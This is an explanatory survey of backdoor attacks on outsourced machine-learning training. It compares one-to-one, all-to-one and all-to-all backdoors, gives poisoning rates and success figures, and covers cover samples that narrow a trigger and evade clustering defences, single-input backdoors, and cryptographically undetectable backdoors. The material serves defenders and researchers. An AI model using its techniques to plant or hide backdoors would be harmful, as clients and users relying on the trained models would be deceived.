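# One-to-one and all-to-one backdoor attacks when machine learning training is outsourced

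## Outsourced training and the two kinds of backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trained into it. The model works normally unless an input contains a secret feature, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose. In an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes), the trigger can be as simple as a yellow sticky note on a road sign. People who do not train their own models are the most exposed. Training a large neural network takes more computing power than most firms own, so they pay a third party to do it, and whoever runs the training can add a backdoor.

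Backdoors differ in how many inputs they affect. A one-to-one backdoor affects a single class. For example, it makes a model classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, while the sticker should have no effect on other signs. An all-to-one backdoor makes the model classify every sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign. A rarer kind, all-to-all, gives each class its own wrong label. A test for one kind can miss another, and most published work assumes all-to-one. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) noted this imbalance in a survey of the field, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. Five years later, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) criticized the same imbalance in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*.

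### The transaction

The usual description of the problem comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). A client wants a neural network, and a trainer produces it. The client designs the network, F, and sends the trainer a description of it, including the number of layers, the size of each layer and the non-linear function the neurons use. The client doesn't have the parameters, Θ, which are the numbers that training has to find. The trainer finds them and sends back Θ′.

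In the formal model, the client sends the trainer only a description of the network. But the services that Gu and colleagues had in mind, such as Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine, also let a client upload its training data, and Gao and colleagues include this upload in their account of outsourcing. In that case, the client sends a network design and a dataset and receives the trained parameters.

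The client does not fully trust the trainer. It keeps some labelled examples to itself, a validation set D_valid that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if

accuracy(F_Θ′, D_valid) ≥ a*

The threshold a* can come from what the client already knows about the task, the accuracy of a simpler model it trained in-house, or a service contract with the trainer.

An honest trainer would return parameters Θ*. An attacker returns Θ_adv instead, and wants both of these to hold:

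accuracy(F_Θadv, D_valid) ≥ a*

F_Θadv(x) = l(x) ≠ F_Θ*(x) for every input x with P(x) = 1

Here F(x) is the class the network scores highest, P is a yes-or-no test for the secret property the attacker chose, and l(x) is the label the attacker wants for x. The backdoored model must pass the client's evaluation and, on every input with the secret property, give the attacker's label where an honestly trained model would have given a different one.

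P can be any property of the input x. For a one-to-one attack, P(x) = 1 means that x shows a stop sign with the sticker. For an all-to-one attack, it means that x shows something with the sticker that is not a speed-limit sign. Real speed-limit signs are excluded because an honest model would also give them the attacker's label. P could also pick out a single photograph.

The client can check only the accuracy condition, because it doesn't know P or l and has no honest Θ* to compare with. The attacker has already trained the model to pass this check. In the digit experiments in *BadNets*, for example, the backdoored networks did about as well on clean images as an honest one. Setting a* below what an honest model would score makes the attack easier, because the backdoored model can then lose some accuracy and still pass.

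Gu and colleagues let the attacker do almost anything during training, but not change the architecture. The attacker can add examples with false labels to the training set (this is called poisoning), change settings such as the learning rate, or set values in Θ by hand. The restriction on architecture rules out the obvious backdoor, which is a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that then overrides the real network's output. A client who asked for four layers and got eight would notice. The backdoor therefore has to fit inside the network that the client designed, using only a different choice of weights. The main technical finding of *BadNets* is that ordinary networks can hold a backdoor this way, so a client can't rule one out by checking that the returned model has the right architecture.

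*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) adopts this attack model and adds the case of a client who downloads a model that a third party tampered with after training. Many later papers test against its detection method.

### Where the attacker can sit

People other than the trainer can also plant a backdoor. Gao and colleagues list six ways to do it, including poisoning software libraries, exploiting training shared between many participants, and tampering with a model's memory after deployment. For a client who outsources part of the work, three attacker positions matter.

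| Attacker's position | What the attacker can alter | What stays out of its reach | What the client can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Training examples and labels, training settings, the loss function, the finished weights | The architecture and the private validation set | The finished weights and its own original data, but not the data or procedure that the trainer really used |
| Supplier of a pre-trained model | Everything about the model it publishes | The client's later retraining and the data for it | The downloaded weights, often a public dataset that supposedly produced them, and its own retraining |
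| Supplier of data | Training examples and labels | The architecture, the loss function and the training run | The whole training set, poison included, and every step of training |

The trainer has by far the most freedom. Gao and colleagues call outsourcing the easiest setting for an attacker, and point out that a trainer can build the evasion of known defences into the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. Meanwhile the client's own copy of the data is clean, and therefore useless as evidence. The poisoned examples went in after the handover. (The clean copy is still handy for testing the model later.)

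A supplier of a pre-trained model has less control, because the client downloads the network and adapts it to a new task, usually by keeping most of the layers and retraining the last few on its own data. This is called transfer learning, and the attacker has to plant a backdoor that survives it. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues consider this harder than attacking a fully outsourced job, and treat full outsourcing as the special case in which the new task is the same as the old one and the client retrains nothing.

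Choosing a target is also harder from this position, because the new task may not have the same classes as the old one. A backdoor that sends stop signs to "speed limit" makes little sense in a network with classes such as "mandatory" and "prohibitory". In the *BadNets* experiment, the attacker trained a network on three types of US road sign, and the client retrained it on five types of Swedish sign. The attack counted as a success if the sticker made the Swedish network wrong more often, whichever wrong label it gave. Accuracy was 74.9% without the sticker and 61.6% with it.

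*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a defence paper, considers an attacker who only supplies the training data. This attacker can modify the dataset at will but has no access to the model's architecture or loss function. The client runs the training itself, but it does not know whether the data is poisoned and has no other samples to use. This is nearly the reverse of outsourced training, where the client has clean data but no control over what happens to it.

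Published experiments often don't separate these positions. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an outsourced job in which the hostile trainer injects the backdoor, but then assumes an attack that only poisons data and leaves the training process standard. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, sorts threat models by how much access the attacker and defender have, from full access down to inputs and outputs only, but does not tie its own experiments to any one of them. This matters to a client reading the results, because a defence that stops a poisoned dataset has only been shown to work against a data supplier. Whether it would also stop a trainer who has read the paper describing it is usually an open question.

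The outsourcing arrangement from 2017 is still in use. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes a client who has a clean dataset and an architecture but lacks the computing power for training, and *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) gives Amazon SageMaker as an example of a third-party service that does this work. Renting only a machine is less risky. *BadNets* also counts the use of Amazon's ready-made virtual machines as outsourcing, which seems too broad, since a client who runs their own training code on a rented machine only has to worry about the machine and its preinstalled software.

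The other current form is buying a finished model, where the client may see much less. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who wants to put a third party's model into a safety-critical system. The developer gets one copy, perhaps as an executable file or an online interface, and can run inputs through it but can't see the weights or the training data. The developer does have a few clean samples for validation, but in the formal threat model the attacker supplies them with the model, so the developer is worse off than the *BadNets* client, who has a private validation set. For AI agents (models that take actions and don't just assign labels), *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studies both an attacker who supplies the examples for further training and one who publishes weights that already contain the backdoor.

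### Attacks as sets of class pairs

"One-to-one" and "all-to-one" need a definition that does not depend on a particular example. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), a paper on detecting attacks with any mix of sources and targets, has the clearest one. It defines an attack as having two parts.

One is a function δ that puts the trigger on an input. For a sticker, δ(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u, where u is the picture of the sticker, m is a mask that is 1 at every pixel the sticker covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This pastes the picture of the sticker over part of the image x.

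The other is a set A of class pairs (s, t), where the source class s is the input's true class and the target class t is the wrong label the attacker wants for it. Source and target must differ, and no source class may appear in two pairs, because one trigger can't make the model give the same input two labels. The attack succeeds if, for every pair in A, the model labels triggered inputs from s as t, while still labeling inputs without the trigger correctly.

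With K classes, the kinds of attack are then easy to write down:

- One-to-one is a single pair, A = {(s, t)}. Gu and colleagues trained a network to read stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, and then tried it on a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it. It worked.
- All-to-one is K − 1 pairs with the same target: every class except t goes to t. In Bolun Wang's slides for the *Neural Cleanse* talk, the same trigger makes a stop sign, a yield sign and a do-not-enter sign all come out as "speed limit".
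- All-to-all is K pairs, one for each class. The standard version sends class i to class i + 1 and the last class back to the first. With the three types of US sign in *BadNets*, stop would become speed limit, speed limit would become warning, and warning would become stop. (This is only an illustration. Gu and colleagues ran their all-to-all attack on handwritten digits.)

Some attacks fall between one-to-one and all-to-one. An attacker can send four classes out of ten to the same target, or split the classes into groups and give each group its own target, an approach Wang, Tian and colleagues study. Attacks without fixed targets fall outside the definition. *BadNets* also includes one of these, a "random target" attack that changes the label of a triggered sign to any wrong label.

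Popovic and colleagues write the same idea as a function φ from true labels to the attacker's labels, with φ(y) = t for all-to-one and φ(y) = (y + 1) mod K for all-to-all. For one-to-one they specify only the victim class and its target. But a function needs a value for every class, so to define φ fully they would also have to specify what happens to a triggered input from a class that the attacker did not choose.

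The definition by pairs also has requirements only for triggered inputs from the source classes and for inputs with no trigger, so it doesn't cover a warning sign with the sticker on it. An attack aimed at one pair can therefore count as a successful one-to-one attack even if the trigger also sends inputs from half the other classes to the target class. Xiang and colleagues call this spill-over collateral damage and rely on it when they apply their detector to single-pair attacks. The published results for the stop-sign attack give the sticker's effect only on stop signs, so they don't show how narrow that backdoor was. It helps a client to distinguish the pairs an attacker intended from the classes on which the trigger works in the finished model. A backdoor is source-specific if it works only on its chosen source classes, and source-agnostic if it works on any input with the trigger, whatever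 the attacker intended.

### Rival names

The literature has no agreed vocabulary, and some of the clashes are bad enough to reverse the meaning of a result.

*BadNets* calls an attack from one class to one other class a "single target attack". Hou and colleagues use the term for both all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, reasoning that each input can be given only one wrong label. Wang, Tian and colleagues use "single-target" for all-to-one attacks.

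*Neural Cleanse* defines a backdoor as a trigger that sends arbitrary inputs to the same label, which is the all-to-one case. It calls a trigger that works on only some source classes a "partial" backdoor. One-to-one is the smallest partial backdoor, and it is the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues tried, with a single pair of digits. If an attacker trains a face-recognition model to label a picture of Obama as Bill Gates without a trigger, they count that as ordinary poisoning, though others might call it a backdoor. An attack on one particular input is therefore a very narrow one-to-one backdoor if the attacker has to add something to the input to set it off. Otherwise, by their definition, it isn't a backdoor.

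The term "One-to-One" is most misleading in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Ni and colleagues, 2022), which applies it to nearly all earlier attacks. The paper counts triggers and targets, so an attack with one trigger and one target class is One-to-One even if the trigger works on every class in the dataset, as in an ordinary all-to-one attack. A defence that "detects One-to-One attacks" in this sense may therefore never have been tested on a backdoor with a single source class. The paper's own "N-to-N" attack hides triggers in the red, green and blue channels of an image, each with its own target class, while its "N-to-One" attack fires only when all three triggers are present. Xiang and colleagues regard attacks of the N-to-N sort as several all-to-one attacks in the same model, and Wang, Tian and colleagues interpret a related "One-to-N"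 design the same way. This interpretation seems right.

Hou and colleagues add "M-to-N", in which each of N targets has M triggers, any one of which is enough to activate it. The survey by Gao and colleagues first divides backdoors into class-specific and class-agnostic ones, which match source-specific and source-agnostic. It then distinguishes variants of the class-agnostic kind by their number of triggers and labels, including "multiple triggers to same label" and "multiple triggers to multiple labels".

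In the *BadNets* digit experiments, Gu and colleagues tested all 90 possible one-to-one attacks, one for each ordered pair of different digits, and one all-to-all attack. They did not test an all-to-one attack on either the digits or the road signs. Later papers nevertheless use "BadNets" as the name of an all-to-one attack. *Neural Cleanse* describes the method as stamping a random subset of the training images with a trigger and relabelling them all to one target, and credits it with over 99% success on the digits. Many later experiments show that all-to-one attacks work, but the 2017 figures are evidence only about one-to-one and all-to-all attacks.

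### Counting what changes and what to search

Suppose a client somehow gets the real trigger for a backdoored classifier with ten classes and adds it to 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. If the attacker's target is class 7, the 100 images from that class can't reveal the backdoor because 7 is already their correct label. That leaves 900 images that can.

A perfect all-to-one backdoor changes the classification of all 900 images to class 7. A perfect one-to-one backdoor with class 3 as its source changes only the 100 images of class 3, or 11.1% of the total. The trigger has no effect on images from the other eight classes.

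The attack success rate is properly the share of triggered inputs from the intended source classes that receive the attacker's label. By that measure, both backdoors score 100%. Popovic and colleagues also include images from the target class and count them as successes, and they remark that this makes little difference when the rate is near 100%. It makes a large difference when a one-to-one backdoor is scored as if it were all-to-one. In the example, the model labels the 100 images of class 3 and the 100 genuine images of class 7 as 7, which gives a rate of 20% (200 of 1,000). Excluding class 7 lowers the rate to 11.1% (100 of 900).

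An all-to-all backdoor misclassifies all 1,000 triggered images, but each target class receives images from only one source class. A client who checks one target at a time therefore sees 100 of the 900 triggered images from other classes assigned to that target, the same 11.1% as for a one-to-one backdoor.

In practice, the client knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so it has to search for both. To look for an all-to-one backdoor, it checks for each class whether some small change would move inputs from all the other classes into that class, which takes K searches. To look for a one-to-one backdoor, it has to check each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes K(K − 1) searches.

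| | One-to-one | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the attack | 1 | K − 1 | K |
| Triggered inputs that change, ten balanced classes, perfect backdoor | 11.1% of those outside the target class | All of those outside the target class | All |
| Candidates to search, 10 classes | 90 pairs | 10 targets | 90 pairs |
| Candidates to search, 43 classes | 1,806 pairs | 43 targets | 1,806 pairs |

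The table includes a 43-class row because a standard set of German road signs has 43 classes. The number of candidate pairs grows quickly with the number of labels. One of the face-recognition models in *Neural Cleanse* has 1,283 labels, so a search by target has 1,283 candidates and a search by pair has 1,644,806. Wang, Yao and colleagues say that searching by pair multiplies the computation by the number of labels, though the exact factor is one less.

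With ten classes, the attacker can leave each class alone or send it to any of the nine others, which gives 10¹⁰ − 1 possible attacks once the empty one is excluded. Every one of these attacks consists of pairs of source and target classes from the same list of 90. A client who could reliably test each pair would therefore catch them all, including all-to-all, which contains ten pairs. Reliable testing is difficult because each test can also raise a false alarm, and 90 tests offer more chances for that than ten.

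### What each kind buys the attacker

An attacker who wants cars to drive through a junction needs only a one-to-one backdoor that changes how stop signs are read, and gains nothing from a sticker that also changes the meaning of a parking sign. Getting past a face-recognition lock is a better use for an all-to-one backdoor. Gao and colleagues give the example of a system that takes anyone in black-framed glasses for the administrator, so the glasses work for the attacker, a friend, or anyone who buys the secret. Neither kind would serve the thief imagined by Hou and colleagues, who wants to enter several managers' offices, each with its own face lock, and therefore needs several targets for the same face.

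A one-to-one backdoor is hard to notice, whether by accident or through a deliberate search. Suppose that something resembling the trigger appears by chance on one ordinary input in 10,000, and that the model handles a million inputs spread evenly over ten classes. An accidental trigger would then appear on 100 inputs. An all-to-one backdoor would mislabel about 90 of them, always with the same wrong label, which somebody may eventually notice. A perfect one-to-one backdoor would mislabel about ten. An attacker can reduce the risk for either kind by picking a trigger that does not occur naturally. For example, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner of the digit images where they put their bright pixels was otherwise always dark.

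A one-to-one backdoor is harder to find by deliberate search than an all-to-one backdoor, because with ten classes the defender has 90 source-target pairs to check instead of ten target classes. The most natural test, which looks for one change that works on every input, also misses a truly narrow one-to-one backdoor, because no such change was trained into the model. That test can find an all-to-one backdoor because its trigger works on any input, which is also what makes the trigger useful to the attacker. An all-to-all backdoor gives up the convenience of a single target class but is somewhat harder to notice, because, as Wang, Tian and colleagues argue, errors spread over many classes look more like a model's natural mistakes.

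A one-to-one backdoor is harder to teach a network than an all-to-one backdoor. For an all-to-one backdoor, the network only has to learn to classify any sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. For a one-to-one backdoor, it has to learn to do this for stop signs but ignore the sticker on other signs, such as yield signs. Adding some mislabelled stop signs with the sticker to the training data does not teach it the second part.

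## How each backdoor is learned and how far it spreads

Suppose an attacker adds only 200 images to the training data, all of them stop signs with the sticker, mislabelled as speed-limit signs. The network could fit this data equally well by classifying anything with the sticker as a speed-limit sign or by doing so only for stop signs with the sticker. In practice it often learns something close to the first rule, which is simpler, so an attacker who wanted a one-to-one backdoor also gets part of an all-to-one backdoor.

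A made-up example shows why the first rule is simpler. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest. Suppose it gives a stop sign and a yield sign 10 points each for their correct class and 2 for "speed limit". The network can learn the backdoor by adding 12 points to "speed limit" whenever it detects the sticker. With the sticker on, both signs are then classified as speed-limit signs, by 14 to 10. To misclassify only the stop sign, the network needs a more elaborate rule, such as adding the points only if it detects both the sticker and a stop sign.

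A network can implement an all-to-one backdoor just by adding a fixed amount to the target label's score whenever the trigger is present. Popovic and colleagues say the model learns the trigger as a strong feature of the target label. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that this is even easier to learn than the ordinary classification task the network is trained on at the same time.

### How far a one-class trigger spreads

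Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how much of the simpler rule a network learns. They trained a small eight-layer network on the German road signs, which have 43 classes. For each source class, they pasted a box-shaped trigger onto 200 images, labelled these as class 0, and added them to the training set. The attacker in this study supplies some of the data but has no influence on the training run. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

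| Source classes | Mislabelled images (share of training data) | Triggered images from the source classes sent to the target | Triggered images from all classes sent to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (0.5%) | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 400 (1.0%) | 99.4% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 1,000 (2.5%) | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 (4.9%) | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| 1 | 2,000 (4.9%) | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The naive one-to-one attack in the first row already spreads about halfway to all-to-one, at 54.6%. This figure slightly overstates the spread because it includes the source class and the genuine images of the target class. Excluding both would lower it to about 52% if all 43 classes were the same size.

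The last two rows have the same number of mislabelled images, but the trigger spreads much further when the images come from ten classes than when they all come from one. The variety of the poisoned images matters more than their number. This makes sense because a rule based only on the sticker is much simpler than one that covers ten kinds of sign.

Tang and colleagues also put the trigger on random images that belong to none of the 43 classes. Even the network with a single source class and 200 poisoned images classified 98.7% of these as the target. On a real road sign, the trigger has to outweigh evidence for the correct class, which a random image doesn't contain. That is probably why nearly half of the triggered road signs were not classified as the target.

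A more recent set of measurements comes from Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They define collateral damage more strictly, as the share of triggered images from neither the source nor the target class that the model assigns to the target. Their attacker also controls only data, and uses roughly the lowest poisoning rate that still gives 90% success. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a one-to-one attack with a patch of three by three pixels caused 54.3% collateral damage. (The close match with Tang and colleagues is partly luck, since the images, networks and poisoning rates were all different.)

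With other triggers, the amount of spread varied widely. A faint chessboard pattern over the whole photograph caused 58.4% collateral damage, but slightly warping the photograph caused only 3.6% and coarsening its colours only 2.5%. The last two attacks used a slightly different network, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a client can't rely on spread to other classes to reveal a one-to-one backdoor.

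This is even less reliable if the attacker is the trainer. A trainer can measure how far the trigger's effect spreads and retrain if it is too broad, whereas a data supplier never sees the finished model and has to guess. The figures above describe attackers who did not measure the spread or retrain to narrow it.

### Cover samples

Even an attacker who only supplies data can narrow the backdoor by adding cover samples, which are pictures of yield signs and other signs that have the sticker but keep their correct labels. A network that has learned to label any sign with the sticker as a speed limit gets these wrong, so training pushes it towards a rule that also takes the sign into account.

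Tang and colleagues tested this with attack images from one source class, amounting to 2% of the training data. Without covers, an attack of about that size sent roughly 60% of all triggered images to the target. Covers amounting to 0.1% of the data, or about 40 pictures, cut misclassification outside the source class to 12.1%. Raising covers to 0.6% cut it to 4.8%, and raising them to 1% only brought it to 4.7%. The backdoor still worked on 96% to 98% of triggered images from the source class throughout, and accuracy on normal images stayed at 96% or more.

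Yang and colleagues added as many cover images as attack images, taking the covers from all the classes except the source and target. The table shows the collateral damage before and after they added the covers. They used 40 classes from TinyImageNet, another set of photographs.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, one source class | German road signs, seven source classes | TinyImageNet, seven source classes |
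|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 54.3% → 24.6% | 98.8% → 6.5% | 90.4% → 34.1% |
| Faint chessboard | 58.4% → 24.4% | 16.3% → 1.0% | 91.2% → 25.0% |
| One changed pixel (four on TinyImageNet) | 36.4% → 4.3% | 85.8% → 4.1% | 82.8% → 29.0% |
| Small blended patch | 41.8% → 6.5% | 10.9% → 1.6% | 83.3% → 20.1% |

Covers helped in every case, but much less on some datasets than on others. On TinyImageNet, the model still classified between a fifth and a third of the triggered images from other classes as the target. Covers also reduced the attack's success rate there, from between 91% and 99% to about 85%. The chessboard row shows the risk of generalising from a single dataset. With seven source classes and no covers, the same kind of trigger had 16.3% collateral damage on road signs and 91.2% on TinyImageNet.

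The results for spiking neural networks are weaker still. These networks pass on information as separate pulses and suit recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. Miah, Vu and Bi (2026), in *T-Backdoor*, used triggers that alter only the timing of such a recording, by delaying it, changing its speed or swapping some of its frames. They chose three source classes out of ten and added covers from the other classes. The attack success rate was between 79% and 84%, but the trigger also worked on 26.8% of recordings from the wrong classes with swapped frames, 28.0% with a delay and 41.3% with a changed speed. On the same dataset, all three kinds of trigger had succeeded at least 98.8% of the time when any class could be the source. Miah and colleagues conclude that the method needs further changes before it works well for chosen source classes.

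These spiking networks were also poor at recognising normal recordings from the three source classes, with an accuracy of 50% to 54% compared with about 67% overall. The attack may have caused some of this gap, or these classes may be harder to recognise. The published figures don't include an honest model's accuracy on the same three classes for comparison.

Miah and colleagues mention an outsourced trainer as one possible attacker, but the attack they tested only poisons data. A trainer also controls the loss function and the weights, so a trainer's backdoor could spread less than the 27% to 41%.

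### Normal and triggered images inside the network

Cover samples also change what a defender can see inside the network. The layers before the last one turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer chooses a label from these numbers alone. Tang and colleagues plotted the representations of all the images that the model assigned to the target class, using the two directions in which the representations varied most.

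Without covers, genuine target images and triggered images formed two separate clouds in the plot. Triggered images from two different source classes partly overlapped, even though they showed different signs. Both facts suggest that the representation of a triggered image came mostly from the trigger. With covers, the two clouds merged. The network now had to use the content of a triggered image to classify it, and the trigger no longer dominated the representation.

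Yang and colleagues measured the separation between triggered images and genuine target images in ordinary attacks without covers. In a late layer, genuine target images had an average similarity of 0.56 to each other on a scale from 0 to 1, while images with the patch trigger had a similarity of only 0.32 to genuine target images. The gap was wider for the one-pixel trigger (0.71 against 0.27) and narrow for the trigger that coarsens colours (0.73 against 0.63), so the separation is fairly small for some triggers even without covers.

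A defender who holds the poisoned training set can look for a class whose images form two clusters. Tang and colleagues found that a simple clustering method no longer identified the target class once the attacker used covers. Their plot shows the two groups overlapping, but only in two dimensions out of hundreds or more. Their own detector uses all the classes to estimate how images normally vary within a class, then tests whether any class looks like a mixture of two groups. They report that it still catches the attack.

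None of this helps a client who outsourced the training, because the client's copy of the data is clean and has no second cluster to find. The trigger's influence is still weaker in this setting, so searches for a single trigger that works on every class tend to miss narrow backdoors.

### One trigger with several targets

In an all-to-all attack, the network has to combine the trigger with the content of the image for every class. Adding a fixed amount to a class's score whenever the trigger appears is not enough, because the same sticker has to shift the prediction to "speed limit" on a stop sign and to "warning" on a speed-limit sign.

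Wang, Tian and colleagues measured how the number of target classes affects attack success on CIFAR-10, with a small white square as the trigger and an attacker who supplies data but doesn't control the training. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack success rate was 87.8% with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Part of this drop occurs because the poisoned images are split among more targets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 0.2% is 100 images. With one target, the model learns the same rule from all 100. With ten targets, each pair of classes gets about ten images if the attacker divides them evenly.

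Poisoning more of the training data closes most of the gap in success between attacks with one target and attacks with several. At a poisoning rate of 5%, success was 97.4% with one target, 87.6% with five and 86.7% with ten. Choosing better targets also narrows the gap. Wang, Tian and colleagues grouped similar classes together, gave each group a target that looks very different from it, and raised success by up to 28%.

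The figures at 5% are more relevant to outsourced training. A data supplier has to keep the poisoning rate low in case someone inspects the data, but a trainer can go well above 5% because the client never sees the training set. An all-to-all backdoor therefore takes a malicious trainer little extra effort, and it may be harder to remove, since several of the defences that removed the single-target backdoor in the same study failed when there were several targets.

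Having many targets is less of a problem if each has its own trigger. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) made all 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photographs into targets by poisoning 0.16% of the training images, or about two images per target. Their trigger is a patch of black and white squares, like a QR code, with a different pattern for each target. On average, the network assigned 80.1% of triggered images to the intended class. The network never has to recognise the source class because the pattern alone determines the answer, so one model covers the same class pairs as a thousand all-to-one attacks.

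Schneider and colleagues used a public pre-trained model to find which classes resemble each other, then gave similar classes similar patterns so that learning one helped with learning the next. With random patterns and the same 2,000 poisoned images, the success rate was 0.1%. With 8,000 poisoned images, still well under 1% of the data, random patterns worked every time. Here too, the attacker could only alter data. A trainer could poison the extra images and wouldn't need matched patterns.

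### Backdoors for a single input

In the experiments so far, backdoors were harder to learn when they were confined to certain classes. But the narrowest kind, which applies to only one particular input, is the easiest to learn.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an input-instance-key attack, in which the key is a single photograph of a face. The attacker can add a few images to the training data of a face-recognition system, but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. In the experiment, the researchers made five copies of the key, added noise that changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and labelled the copies with another person's name. They then added the copies to a collection of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

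After training, Chen and colleagues tested the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it. The model gave them all the attacker's label in each of the experiment's ten repetitions. Accuracy on normal images was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on clean data. When they used a different photograph as the key, the success rate was 0%. The attack even worked when only the last layer learned from the poisoned set and the other layers had been trained on clean data.

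To learn this backdoor, the network only has to memorise one picture, and large networks have plenty of capacity for that. A trigger that works on many faces needs more examples. When Chen and colleagues used a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, they needed 57 poisoned images to reach a success rate of around 90%. The sunglasses also worked on other people's faces, while the backdoor learned from the five noisy copies worked for only one photograph.

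The test images differed from the key photograph only by faint noise, so the experiment doesn't show that the same person would get past the camera on another day, in different light or at a different angle. It shows that a model can contain a backdoor that has no measurable effect on other images and that a client would be very unlikely to find by trying out images. A trainer could plant the same backdoor using as many varied photographs of the person as it liked. Chen and colleagues point out that an insider with access to the system could skip the poisoning and change the parameters directly.

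*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes a related attack, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the model gets one specific input wrong. Whoever submits that input need not cooperate. For example, a retailer might want a spam filter to block a competitor's email, which the retailer cannot edit. Neither this attack nor the face photograph involves a separate trigger that the attacker could move to another input, so both are ordinary poisoning by the strict definition in *Neural Cleanse*. For a client, though, the damage is the same as from a backdoor.

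A backdoor that takes a single poisoned example to plant is different from one that works on a single input. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one poisoned example is enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can add this example to the training data needs only a rough idea of what the other data look like.

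The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose that some feature is zero in all the ordinary data. The attacker adds one example with a large value η in that feature, zero everywhere else, and the label 1. Let a be the weight that the model learns for the feature. Only two things influence a: the error on the poisoned example and the usual penalty on large weights. For a model that predicts a number, training therefore minimises

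½a² + C(1 − aη)²

where C sets how much errors count relative to the penalty. The minimum is at

a = 2Cη / (1 + 2Cη²)

The model's output for the poisoned example is aη, which is close to 1 when η is large. The attacker can then push the output for any input up to 1 by putting a large enough value in the unused feature. Inputs without the trigger have a zero in that feature, so the model gives them exactly the same output as an honestly trained model would. Peinemann and colleagues also prove a version for ordinary data that vary slightly in the chosen direction. In that case, the backdoor works with high probability and has a small effect on normal inputs.

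In a test on a spam dataset, the model gave the attacker's label to every email with the trigger, while accuracy on normal emails fell from 82.9% to 81.8%. On a dataset of phishing websites, the model again gave the attacker's label to every input with the trigger, and accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92.4%. It remains a hypothesis that one poisoned training example is enough to plant a backdoor in a deep network.

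This backdoor is as broad as possible because the trigger works on any input, so a small amount of poison doesn't imply a narrow backdoor. One-to-one and all-to-one attacks are the same here because both datasets have only two classes. A malicious trainer wouldn't need even the one poisoned example, since it could set the weight a by hand.

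## What to demand from the trainer: data and proof of training

A client who receives only the finished weights has to look for a backdoor by examining the model, and for some models no practical examination can find one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The client therefore has good reason to ask for evidence about the training itself, such as the data, a log of the run or a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure.

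### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The classifier is accurate, but the trainer can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The trainer sells this service to applicants.

The formal definition has two algorithms. Backdoor trains a model h̃ and also produces a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite label:

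h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The two labels are −1 and 1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. An efficient algorithm's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. A client with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possibility.

If the client can only run inputs through the model, the attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check signatures. The attacker adds a routine alongside the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine outputs the attacker's label, and otherwise the classifier's answer stands. To find an input on which the backdoored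 and original models differ, the client would have to forge a signature. For the same reason, even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof relies on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it needs no other assumption.

A client who can read the weights is better off, because the paper's construction does not hide the checking routine. The routine is an extra piece of network, much like the second network that the *BadNets* client would notice. Counting layers is not enough to find it, because for some signature schemes the routine fits into four layers, so a network that already has four or more gets no deeper. The client has to compare the width and connections of each layer with its own design.

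Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a client who reads every weight, though only for simpler networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The rest of the training is honest and uses the client's own data. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the hidden features and flips the label. The client can inspect the data, the weights and even the random numbers without finding anything wrong.

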